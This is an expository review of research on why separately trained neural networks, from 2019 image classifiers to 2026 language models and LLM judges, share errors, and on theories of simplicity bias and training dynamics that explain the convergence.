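Researchers nearly always find that separately trained networks share more errors than expected from their accuracies alone. They also find many errors that only one network makes. The best-known measurements on image classifiers date from 2019 and 2020 and cover mostly convolutional networks, which newer designs have overtaken. Evidence on current systems comes mainly from language models.

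### Shared errors on ImageNet

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers with an average accuracy of 75.6%. Across the 2,145 pairs, both networks were right or both were wrong on an average of 85% of the pictures. If their errors had been independent, networks with the same accuracies would have reached 62%. These two figures correspond to an error consistency of about 0.6.

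All 66 networks were right on 27.8% of the pictures, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%. If their errors were independent, practically no pictures would fall into either group.

On 4.7% of the pictures, all 66 networks are wrong, so some pictures must mislead nearly all networks or have the wrong label. This overlap would be very unlikely if some pictures were easy for every network and the networks erred independently on the rest. To match the averages, 65% of the pictures would have to be easy, and each network would have to get 69% of the others wrong. All 66 networks would then be right on 65% of the pictures and would almost never all be wrong. That 65% is higher than the real figure, partly because the weakest networks are right on little more than half of the pictures.

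The pattern also holds at much higher accuracy. Mania and colleagues used an automated search to generate many classifiers for CIFAR-10 and compared 20 chosen at random. Their average accuracy was 96.8%, and two networks were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of the pictures. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 93.8%. Error consistency is again about 0.6.

These measurements were meant to explain why researchers can use one test set for years without being misled by it. Among many networks, some will score too well because the test pictures happen to suit them. But similar networks benefit from the same pictures, so testing one more of them adds little risk of a misleading score. With 50,000 test pictures, a standard calculation allows about 257,000 networks before the risk that at least one score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for the observed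 similarity raises the number of networks about fourfold.

### A shared order of learning

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) on ImageNet and recorded, after each pass through the training data, what share of the copies classified each picture correctly. For most pictures, either nearly all the copies were right or nearly none were, and pictures moved from the second group to the first as training went on. If the copies had learned independently, the shares would have clustered around the average accuracy.

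Averaging a picture's share over the whole of training gives a score for how early networks learn it. Hacohen and colleagues correlated these scores between groups of networks:

| Groups compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 13 ResNet-50s and 13 others | 0.99 |
| 27 ResNet-50s and 6 DenseNets | 0.97 |
| 27 ResNet-50s and 22 AlexNets | 0.87 |

The last value is high even though AlexNet misclassifies 45% of the pictures and ResNet-50 only 24%. The ResNet-50s first learned the pictures that AlexNet also gets right, then learned others. Each score is an average over several networks, which removes most of the randomness of single runs. A correlation of 0.99 therefore shows that the average order is reproducible, but two individual runs may follow it much less closely.

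The order in which networks learn to classify pictures depends little on the exact training examples. When Hacohen and colleagues split a training set into separate parts and trained a group of networks on each, the groups learned a shared set of test pictures in almost the same order. Networks without nonlinear functions also began by learning the same pictures as ordinary networks.

Three controls show that the order isn't a property of neural networks or of the data alone:

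- **Random labels.** Networks can memorise pictures with shuffled labels perfectly, but each one memorises them in a different order.
- **Artificial data.** Networks that learned to separate points from two overlapping normal distributions showed no common order, and those trained on artificial striped patches showed little until late in training.
- **Another learning method.** AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that correlated with the networks' at only 0.35. When it worked from the activations of a trained network instead of pixels, the correlation fell to 0.05.

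Hacohen and colleagues found the common order in every real dataset they tried. They did not explain why particular pictures are easy. They noted that the same picture can be easy in one dataset and hard in another.

They also gave the ResNet-50s pictures that belong to none of the classes the networks had learned. The networks agreed most on photographs of indoor scenes, less on computer-generated pictures and least on random pixels. In all three cases, they agreed more than they would have by picking classes at random.

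### Differences between seeds

Fort and colleagues describe networks trained from different random starting points as entirely different functions, while the networks that a single run passes through are much alike. They tested three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, which reached accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Snapshots from late in one run made similar predictions, but the final networks of two runs disagreed far more often.

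The contrast persists on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then showed them photographs of house numbers, for which none of the ten classes is right. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.384 among five separate runs and 0.153 among five samples from one run. (These values compare five networks at once, so they are not on the same scale as the values for pairs given earlier.)

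Fort and colleagues differ from Mania and Hacohen mostly in their choice of baseline. Networks trained from different seeds agree more than networks with independent errors would, but less than snapshots of a single run do. Fort and colleagues also plotted the disagreement that independent errors would produce, and their separately trained networks disagreed less than that. The ten CIFAR-10 runs described earlier disagreed on 5.7% of the pictures, whereas networks with the same accuracy but independent errors would have disagreed on about 11.6%.

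Fort and colleagues also varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately, and found that the starting weights had the larger effect. Even with both fixed, two runs didn't give exactly the same predictions on a graphics processor, though they did on a TPU, Google's specialised chip.

In another experiment, two trained networks were connected by a curved path through the space of possible weights, chosen so that every network along it had nearly the same accuracy. The predictions still changed along the path. Two networks can therefore compute different functions even when a continuous path of similarly accurate networks connects them.

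These differences are useful for ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still uses Fort and colleagues' account to explain why ensembles work well. It notes that ensembles commonly have five networks and that adding more brings diminishing returns.

### Networks and people

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks with human observers, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Besides ordinary photographs, they used line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the last kind, they also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates:

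| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |

The networks' errors were far more similar to one another than people's errors were, and they overlapped with people's errors hardly more than would be expected by chance. The highest similarity between two networks' errors was 0.793, for a 121-layer DenseNet and an 18-layer residual network. This figure probably overstates how similar the two are, because it is the largest of many.

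Pictures with conflicting shape and texture expose this difference between networks and people well. If the shape counts as the right answer, networks that go by texture will get the same pictures wrong, while people get them right. But networks and people also had near-zero consistency on line drawings, so texture can't be the whole explanation.

In some of the comparisons, unequal accuracy limits how high error consistency can be. On silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and networks 54%, so the maximum was 0.56.

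More accurate networks made errors more like people's on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or the pictures with conflicting textures. On ordinary photographs, their errors were less like people's. According to Goel and colleagues, Geirhos and others later saw early signs that networks trained on much more data err more like people. In the benchmark of 52 networks described earlier, there was still a gap between networks' errors and people's.

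### Fifty networks and one explanation

High agreement can also justify studying one network in place of many. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, did this with 50 small transformers that differed only in seed. The networks had to decide whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or rank 1 from its first 128 Frobenius traces. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and its rank measures how many independent families of rational solutions it has. For most primes $p$, the trace $a_p$ is $p + 1$ minus the number of points on the curve in arithmetic modulo $p$.

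The data contained 62,298 curves, a fifth of which were used for testing. The networks correctly classified 98.7% of the rank-0 curves and 99.5% of the rank-1 curves. Pairs of networks agreed on 99.2% of the test curves on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%.

The networks' weights looked very different. For each pair, Konda mixed the two sets of weights in 21 proportions and tested the resulting networks. On average, the worst mixture got 56% of the curves wrong. Konda acknowledges that much of this may reflect only the arbitrary order and scale of the hidden units, because he didn't match them up before mixing.

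He concludes that all 50 networks effectively compute the same function. That fairly describes what the networks get right, but their accuracy alone accounts for most of the agreement. If their errors were independent, they would still have agreed on about 98.2% of the curves. The table compares his results with those of Mania and colleagues. Its last three columns are approximate values calculated from the reported averages.

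| Networks | Accuracy | Both right or both wrong | Same, if errors were independent | Error consistency | Share of a network's errors that another shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 ImageNet classifiers | 75.6% | 85% | 62% | 0.6 | 69% |
| 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers | 96.8% | 97.5% | 93.8% | 0.6 | 61% |
| 50 elliptic-curve transformers | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 0.55 | 55% |

Raw agreement rises from 85% to 99.2%, while the share of common errors falls slightly. The elliptic-curve networks are almost always right, and when one is wrong, another is also wrong on the same input only slightly more than half the time.

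The test was also easier than it looks, because 60.4% of the test curves have the same traces and rank as some curve in the training data. The most central network, whose predictions Konda used to represent the group, was right on 99.7% of these curves and 98.9% of the rest, so it did more than memorize the training curves. Still, agreement between the networks on the other 39.6% alone would be a stricter measure of their similarity.

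Konda then examined how this central network works. A classifier that reads only 20 of the 512 hidden units in its second layer can distinguish the two ranks almost perfectly. Three of the five most informative units weight the traces at prime positions almost exactly as in the Mestre-Nagao sum, a formula that mathematicians already used to estimate the rank:

$$S(B) = \frac{1}{\log B}\sum_{p < B} \frac{a_p \log p}{p}.$$

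The sum, which leaves out a few exceptional primes for each curve, should approach $\tfrac12$ for rank 0 and $-\tfrac12$ for rank 1 as $B$ grows. The training data did not contain this formula. The most informative unit's weights had a correlation of 0.95 with those in the sum.

Konda's evidence that the explanation extends to the other 49 networks is limited to some broad features. In every network, average attention to prime positions was at least twice that to other positions, and a simple linear formula could recover a related quantity, the logarithm of the curve's $L$-value, from the final activations. The analysis of single units covers only the central network. That network is barely more central than the others, because all pairs disagree on between 0.5% and 1.2% of the curves. It represents the 50 networks' predictions reasonably well, but their agreement doesn't establish that they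 all use the same sum.

### Language models err more alike as they improve

Goel and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of language models. They sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy on each of two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They then averaged each model's CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. Leaving out pairs from the same developer excluded most pairs in which one model was derived from the other.

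More accurate models had clearly higher CAPA on both collections, and the trend also held within individual subjects. Models were only slightly more similar on hard questions than on easy ones, so Goel and colleagues think difficulty explains little of the trend. It was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. Models with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture, did not seem different enough to reverse the trend.

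Greater confidence may account for part of the rise, because the full form of CAPA would increase if more accurate models were simply more certain of their answers. Goel and colleagues found similar but less clear trends with other measures.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler measure: how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Their answers matched substantially more often for accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

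Better partial knowledge can inflate this measure, although correct answers can't. Suppose each question has four options. Two models that spread their wrong answers evenly will agree on a third of the questions they both miss. If both can rule out the same wrong option, they will agree on half, and if both can rule out the same two, they will always agree. This can happen without the models sharing any peculiar belief. The paper acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and may attract better models.

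### Judges and supervisors

Shared errors matter when one language model evaluates another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge the free-text answers of 39 models, without showing them the correct answers. The judges' scores correlated with their similarity to the models they scored, as measured by CAPA, at 0.84 on average, but accurate models tend to be similar to the judges and also deserve higher scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and was statistically significant for all nine.

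One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on the multiple-choice test (41% versus 51%).

Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler mechanism would produce the same result, since a judge that has learned a falsehood will accept wrong answers based on it, whichever model gives them. In either case, choosing a judge from another developer doesn't guarantee an independent assessment.

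Similarity also affects how much one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, a small model that has learned a task labels examples, and a larger model learns from those labels. Goel and colleagues paired four small models with three larger ones on 15 language tasks. The larger model gained more when its errors differed from those of its supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between CAPA similarity and the gain. When they controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation fell to −0.35, so similarity explains about an eighth of the variation in the gain that the accuracy difference leaves unexplained.

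The average accuracies show how much room for improvement there was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger model before training | 75.1% |
| Small supervisor | 79.2% |
| Larger model trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Larger model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the model trained on correct labels gets right | 89.2% |

Goel and colleagues found that the larger model trained by the supervisor correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the model trained on correct labels got wrong. They attribute these correct answers entirely to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. That conclusion goes too far, because two training runs of the same model also make different errors. A second run on the correct labels would get some of these questions right without the supervisor's help, and subtracting that run's rate from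 42.2% would give a better estimate of what the supervisor contributed.

### Models of 2026

Newer studies confirm that leading models share errors, though they use different measures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports an average pairwise correlation between the errors of 15 frontier models of 0.46 on a mix of benchmarks they had nearly mastered, and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. This correlation equals error consistency when two models have the same accuracy, so the frontier models seem to share a somewhat smaller proportion of their errors than the ImageNet classifiers of 2019 did.

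Averages over pairs don't show how often all the models fail together. All 15 models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in the first test and on 6 of 200 in the second, about 3% each time. A standard statistical model with a single common cause, fitted to the correlations between pairs, predicts only 0.1% and 0.5%. The gap remained when the comparison included just one model per provider. An ensemble that always picks one of the models' own answers can't get these questions right.

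*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two answers is better. On RewardBench, a set of such comparisons, the errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for judges within Google's Gemini family. The average correlation between a frontier judge and a judge with openly available weights was only 0.07.

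The low correlation suggests that a weaker judge can add more independent evidence than another strong one. But unequal accuracy also lowers the correlation. With error rates of 5% and 25%, for example, it can't exceed 0.40.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides a counterexample. It scores how far each model's answers deviate from the desired ones on 62 tasks. The scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, whereas those of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. With 62 tasks, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36. The measure is also unusual, and two models could have unrelated deviation scores and still choose the same wrong options in a multiple-choice test. The result is a reason to doubt that the best models are alike on every kind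 of task, but it doesn't refute the trend on benchmarks.

### Training data, leaks and wrong answer keys

Shared training data are the most obvious reason for shared errors. All 66 ImageNet classifiers learned from the same labelled photographs, and language models learn from overlapping collections of text. But the experiments by Hacohen and colleagues show that networks can become similar without seeing identical examples, as long as the examples come from the same source. Developers also train models on the outputs of other models (distillation). According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), an audit by Kuai and colleagues traced dependence between model families to shared training text, distillation and similar methods of alignment training. The audit also linked stronger dependence to judges that approve too many answers.

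Models can also make the same errors because of the questions themselves, for example when one wrong option is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a correction for this. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide, and counts only agreement beyond that level as similarity. This removes the effect of tempting options but also any bias that all the models share, so the method is better at finding unusually similar pairs than at measuring how similar models are overall.

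The way researchers ask the questions also matters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 language models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from preferences for certain answer letters, and it followed the letter when Ali reordered the options. This pattern depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model found it in every arrangement, just a marginal pattern remained, which he linked to the same model and two pairs of near-identical models. Testing each question with its options in several orders is an easy way to guard against this effect.

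Leaked benchmarks are another possible explanation. If several models were trained on the same test questions and answers, they will all get those questions right and make errors only on others. This raises error consistency in the same way as a mix of easy and hard questions does. But leaked correct answers can't explain why two models give the same *wrong* answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tests for leaks in the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave to 568 events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and 0.78 on the 414 questions that showed no sign of a leak. Leaks therefore don't explain the correlation, but the way error is measured might. If the error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), every surprising outcome pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction. If half of the events happened, and each model's forecasts varied around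 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, independently of the outcome and of the other models, their errors would still correlate at about 0.86. The paper contrasts its result with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, which is meaningful only if the human figures measure error in the same way.

Wrong answer keys are potentially the most misleading cause, because they affect good models most. If the key to a question is wrong, every model that knows the right answer counts as wrong, and all of these models appear to make the same error. Suppose that 3% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and that two models' real errors are independent. If models never match a wrong key by accident, the wrong keys alone produce these values:

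| Real accuracy of both models | Apparent error consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.36 |

Apparent similarity rises steeply with accuracy even though the models have no real errors in common beyond chance. This effect can't explain much of the trend that Goel and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, where a strong model such as Llama-3.1-70B got only about half of their selected questions right. It could explain a large part of the correlation between frontier models on benchmarks they have nearly mastered. The first answer keys to check are those for the 22 questions that all 15 frontier models missed, along with the labels of the ImageNet pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

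When several models agree on an answer that conflicts with the reference, it can be hard to tell whether the models share an error or the reference is wrong. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered yes-or-no questions about ten features of 300 writing systems. On 172 of the 3,000 questions, all four disagreed with a reference database. If the models had erred independently and all questions were equally hard, each would have had to be wrong 49% of the time to produce that many unanimous errors, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The models may have learned from the same mistaken accounts of little-known scripts, or the database may be wrong about some of them. A specialist would have to check the individual scripts to find out.

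## Why separate training runs reach similar functions

Separate training runs usually use the same data, but that alone doesn't explain why the resulting networks make similar errors on new inputs. The data specify the right answers only for the training inputs, and a large network can fit those answers with an enormous number of functions that differ on other inputs. Something must therefore make training more likely to produce some of these functions than others.

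### The random-label puzzle

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) found that ordinary image classifiers could memorise CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels without any change to the training settings. Their error on test pictures was about 90%, which is chance level for ten classes.

Networks can fit random labels, which rules out the simplest explanation for why they do well on new data, that they can only represent simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that networks with this limit would have had high training error on random labels.

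For 100 new pictures and ten classes, there are $10^{100}$ possible sets of answers, and a sufficiently flexible network could give any of them while still fitting the training data. If each run produced one of these sets at random, two runs would agree on about 10% of the new pictures. The ten CIFAR-10 runs described earlier agreed on about 94%. Most of this agreement would be explained if training tended to produce accurate functions, but to explain the shared errors, training must also produce some partly wrong functions more often than others.

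### Random weights already favour some functions

One possible source of this preference exists before training starts, because random weights produce some functions far more often than others. Take a single unit with two binary inputs that outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise. There are 16 functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the functions have these probabilities:

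| Function | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| Always 0, always 1 | 27.1% |
| Ten others, including OR and "copy $x_1$" | 4.2% |
| AND and its negation | 2.1% |
| XOR and its negation | 0 |

If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 6.25%. The two constant functions together account for more than half of all weight settings. XOR never occurs because a single unit can't compute it.

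Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which can compute almost every function of its inputs. These inputs allow 128 patterns and therefore $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

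If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be about $10^{-19}$. In fact, some functions appeared many times. The function with frequency rank $r$ had a probability close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

If this formula holds for all $2^{128}$ functions, the most common function is about 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the rarest. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion samples can't measure probabilities far below $10^{-10}$.

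The frequent functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of how briefly something can be described:

$$P(f) \leq 2^{-aK(f) + b}.$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights give the function $f$, and $K(f)$ approximates the length in bits of its shortest description. The exact length (the Kolmogorov complexity) is uncomputable, so researchers measure how well the list of the function's 128 outputs compresses. A list of 128 zeros has a very short description, while the shortest description of a typical random list is about as long as the list itself. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, a function that takes 20 bits to describe has a probability of at most one in a million, and one that takes 100 bits has a probability of at most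 about $10^{-30}$.

The bound applies only if the rule for turning weights into functions is simple and many weight settings give the same function. It implies that any bias in a network makes complex functions improbable, but it doesn't prove that the network has a bias.

### How strong the bias must be

The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so complex functions far outnumber simple ones and would outweigh a mild preference for simplicity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* that networks succeed because the probability that random weights produce a function $f$ is roughly $P(f) \sim 2^{-K(f)}$, which cancels this growth. Random weights then produce simple and complex functions about equally often, although any particular simple function is far more likely than any particular complex one.

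To test this, they used ten-layer networks and weakened the bias in some of them by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 input patterns and tested it on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and picking one of them at random gives 50% accuracy on the test patterns, on average. Networks with the normal bias did much better than this when the target function was simple. Networks with the weakened bias did significantly worse on the same targets, even though random weights still produced the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times more often than the average function. Both kinds of network performed poorly on very complex targets.

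This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between simplicity and frequency because it tests what happens when the bias changes. But larger starting weights also change how training proceeds, so the weaker bias may not explain the whole difference.

A preference for simplicity can also hurt learning. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), earlier research used transformers' extreme simplicity bias to construct datasets on which transformers fail to learn from noisy data.

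### Does training find the functions that random weights favour?

Large networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the procedure of small steps on small batches described in the first section, not by drawing random weights until one setting fits the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked whether the two methods would find the same functions.

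If $P(f)$ is the probability of a function under random weights and $S$ is the training set, Bayes' rule gives its probability among random networks that fit $S$:

$$P(f \mid S) = \begin{cases} P(f)/P(S) & \text{if } f \text{ fits } S, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit. The main comparison had four steps:

1. Choose 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST for training and 100 for testing, and label each as even or odd.
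2. Train the same architecture from a million random starting points until it fits the training set. Record each network's 100 test answers, which count as its "function".
3. Estimate $P(f \mid S)$ for the same 100 test digits, using a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.
4. Compare how often each set of answers occurs under the two methods.

There are about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers, but the same few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability under each method. A function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random-weight estimate. The two probabilities were also correlated in comparisons on clothing pictures, film reviews and radar measurements.

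High accuracy alone would not concentrate the probability this much. If each test digit independently had a 1.88% chance of being misclassified, covering 90% of the runs would take more than a million different sets of answers.

The same experiment suggests why separate runs share errors. Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of misclassification varied greatly between digits, and that errors on different digits were nearly independent within a run. As described earlier, such a mix of easy and hard inputs raises error consistency even between runs that err independently. If a run gets input $i$ wrong with probability $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all inputs, the value is about

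$$\kappa = \frac{\text{variance of } p_i}{\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)}.$$

If two of 100 inputs each have a 50% chance of being misclassified in each run and the others have a 1% chance, the average error is 1.98% and the error consistency is 0.24. Under the formula, runs share errors because the same inputs are difficult for every run, which a bias towards certain functions could explain.

The comparison is limited because it treats a network's 100 yes-or-no answers as its whole function, so two networks that count as identical may still differ on other digits. It also estimates the random-weight probabilities from infinitely wide networks instead of sampling the trained architecture directly.

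*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of the study with ten-layer networks, also predicts how complex the functions found by SGD will be. A function that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random training examples with probability $(1 - \epsilon)^m$, which is about 0.1% for an error of 10% and 64 examples. The prediction multiplies this factor by the probability of each level of complexity under random weights. It was fairly accurate for three target functions, several training set sizes, and both the normal and the weakened bias.

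### The case for a bias in training itself

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) tested the random-weight explanation. They drew random weights for a small convolutional network until they had 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 training pictures of the digits 0 and 7. These networks averaged about 83% accuracy on new pictures, while networks trained with SGD averaged 96.3%.

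An earlier study found little difference between random and trained networks. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the study's starting weights, which were so large that SGD nearly stopped once it had fitted the training data. In Peleg and Hein's own experiment, SGD reached only 83.6% with those starting weights. The random networks were unaffected because the scale of the weights doesn't change which class they choose.

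Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted the training data, and SGD improved nearly all of them. Making the networks wider helped SGD but barely affected the random networks. Making them deeper mostly hurt both or left SGD unchanged, which suggests that the architecture is the cause.

SGD's bias toward accurate functions is enough to make separate runs more alike, because two highly accurate networks must agree on most inputs. With two classes, two networks that are each 96.3% accurate must agree on at least 92.6% of inputs, while two that are each 83% accurate might agree on only 66%.

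Sixteen pictures is a tiny training set, and larger sets make it impractical to find fitting networks by chance. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got around this by using networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1. Their algorithm repeatedly flips a few weights and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. From the strength of the correction needed to visit all combinations equally, it estimates how many weight settings produce each one. The table gives the accuracy of typical random networks that fit the training data and of networks trained by gradient descent, for the basic architecture and ten classes:

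| Training pictures | Digits, random | Digits, trained | Clothing, random | Clothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows, so the studies disagree partly because they used different amounts of data. The gap in error rates, measured in percentage points, shrinks for both datasets, but the ratio of error rates rises for digits. With 30 pictures, the random networks make 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones, and with 600 they make 2.2 times as many. For clothing, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

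Random networks that fit the data also became more alike in accuracy as the training set grew. This doesn't show that they made the same predictions, since neither Pakman and colleagues nor Peleg and Hein compared errors picture by picture. The evidence suggests that the architecture provides a strong bias and gradient training adds to it, but how much each contributes to shared errors is still unclear.

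### Similar stages of training

Separate runs might also reach similar functions because training takes them through similar stages. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) conjectures that a network first learns what a simple classifier could learn, then adds more complex distinctions without losing the simple ones.

To make this precise, let $F_t$ be the network's prediction at time $t$, $G$ the prediction of a simpler classifier and $Y$ the correct label. The information about the label that the two predictions share is

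$$\mu_Y(F_t; G) = I(F_t; Y) - I(F_t; Y \mid G),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information introduced earlier. Early in training, the conjecture is that $\mu_Y(F_t; G) \approx I(F_t; Y)$, meaning that the simple classifier accounts for everything the network has learned about the label. Later, $\mu_Y(F_t; G) \approx I(G; Y)$, meaning that the network still has everything the simple classifier knows.

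The paper tested this by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and comparing a deep convolutional network with shallower ones. The experiment supported the conjecture, and the deep network retained the simpler functions even after it began to overfit. The results also fit the finding by Hacohen and colleagues that a ResNet-50 first learns the pictures that the older AlexNet gets right.

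The conjecture doesn't give a general measure of complexity, and the right measure may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights. Some tasks also have no useful simple stage. In a parity task, the answer is 1 when an odd number of selected inputs are 1. According to *Sometimes less is more*, parity is hard to learn mainly because there are no simpler correlations that a network could learn first. XOR is the smallest example, because knowing only one of its two inputs doesn't help predict the answer.

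*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) represents a network at each moment of training by the probabilities the network gives to every class for every input. With $N$ inputs and $C$ classes, these probabilities define a point in a space of $N(C-1)$ dimensions, or 450,000 for the CIFAR-10 training set. The point traces a path as the network trains. Networks with different architectures, sizes, training methods and starting weights followed paths that lay close to one surface with only a few effective dimensions.

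On the training data, some of this similarity is unavoidable. Networks that start with little information give roughly equal probabilities to all classes, and networks that fit the data perfectly end near the correct labels, so their training paths start and end in similar places. The paths also stay close to the same low-dimensional surface in between, which is more informative. But two networks on that surface can still make very different predictions.

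*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the low dimension comes from the task, not from any inflexibility of the networks. It uses linear models, where we can calculate the course of training exactly. Under gradient descent with squared error, the error along the $i$-th principal direction of the inputs after $t$ steps is

$$e_i(t) = (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t\,e_i(0),$$

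where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs in that direction and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.01$, a direction with variance 10 has lost 99.5% of its error after 50 steps, while one with variance 0.1 has lost only 5%. If a few directions contain most of the variance, nearly all the early change in predictions happens along them, whatever the starting weights.

The formula also shows that separate runs stay different in the slow directions, where each run keeps most of its random starting point. This matches what Benjamin and colleagues observed in real networks, whose predictions followed nearly the same path at first and then separated. The formula is exact only for linear models.

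### What very wide networks predict

A network with infinitely wide hidden layers is much simpler to analyse because, under suitable scaling and with very small training steps, it behaves like a kernel method. A kernel method predicts the answer for a new input from the answers to the training inputs, weighted by how closely each training input is related to the new one. The kernel $K(x, x')$ is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs for $x$ and $x'$ with respect to the weights. It measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$.

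In an ordinary network, this kernel depends on the seed and changes during training. In the infinite limit, known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) limit, it does neither. If $X$ contains the training inputs, $y$ their correct outputs and $f_0$ the function that the network computes before training, then training to zero squared error gives

$$f(x) = K_{xX}K_{XX}^{-1}\,y + \Big[f_0(x) - K_{xX}K_{XX}^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

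The first term is the same for every seed. The bracket is what remains of the random starting function, and its average over seeds is zero. If the network starts with an output of zero for every input, the bracket is zero and all runs reach the same function. Otherwise, they should disagree mostly on inputs where the first term is close to the boundary between classes. For example, suppose the sign of the output determines the class and the bracket is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4. Two runs then disagree on about 4% of inputs where the first term is 0.8, but on 48% of those where it is 0.1.

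*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* also compares this limit with actual training on telling even digits from odd ones. The average errors were close, at 1.69% for the limit and 1.88% for SGD. But the limit strongly favoured one set of answers with two errors, and it never produced the sets of answers that about a third of the SGD runs reached. On this task, the limit predicts accuracy well but underestimates how much separate runs vary. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the limit's infinitely small training steps may be the reason.

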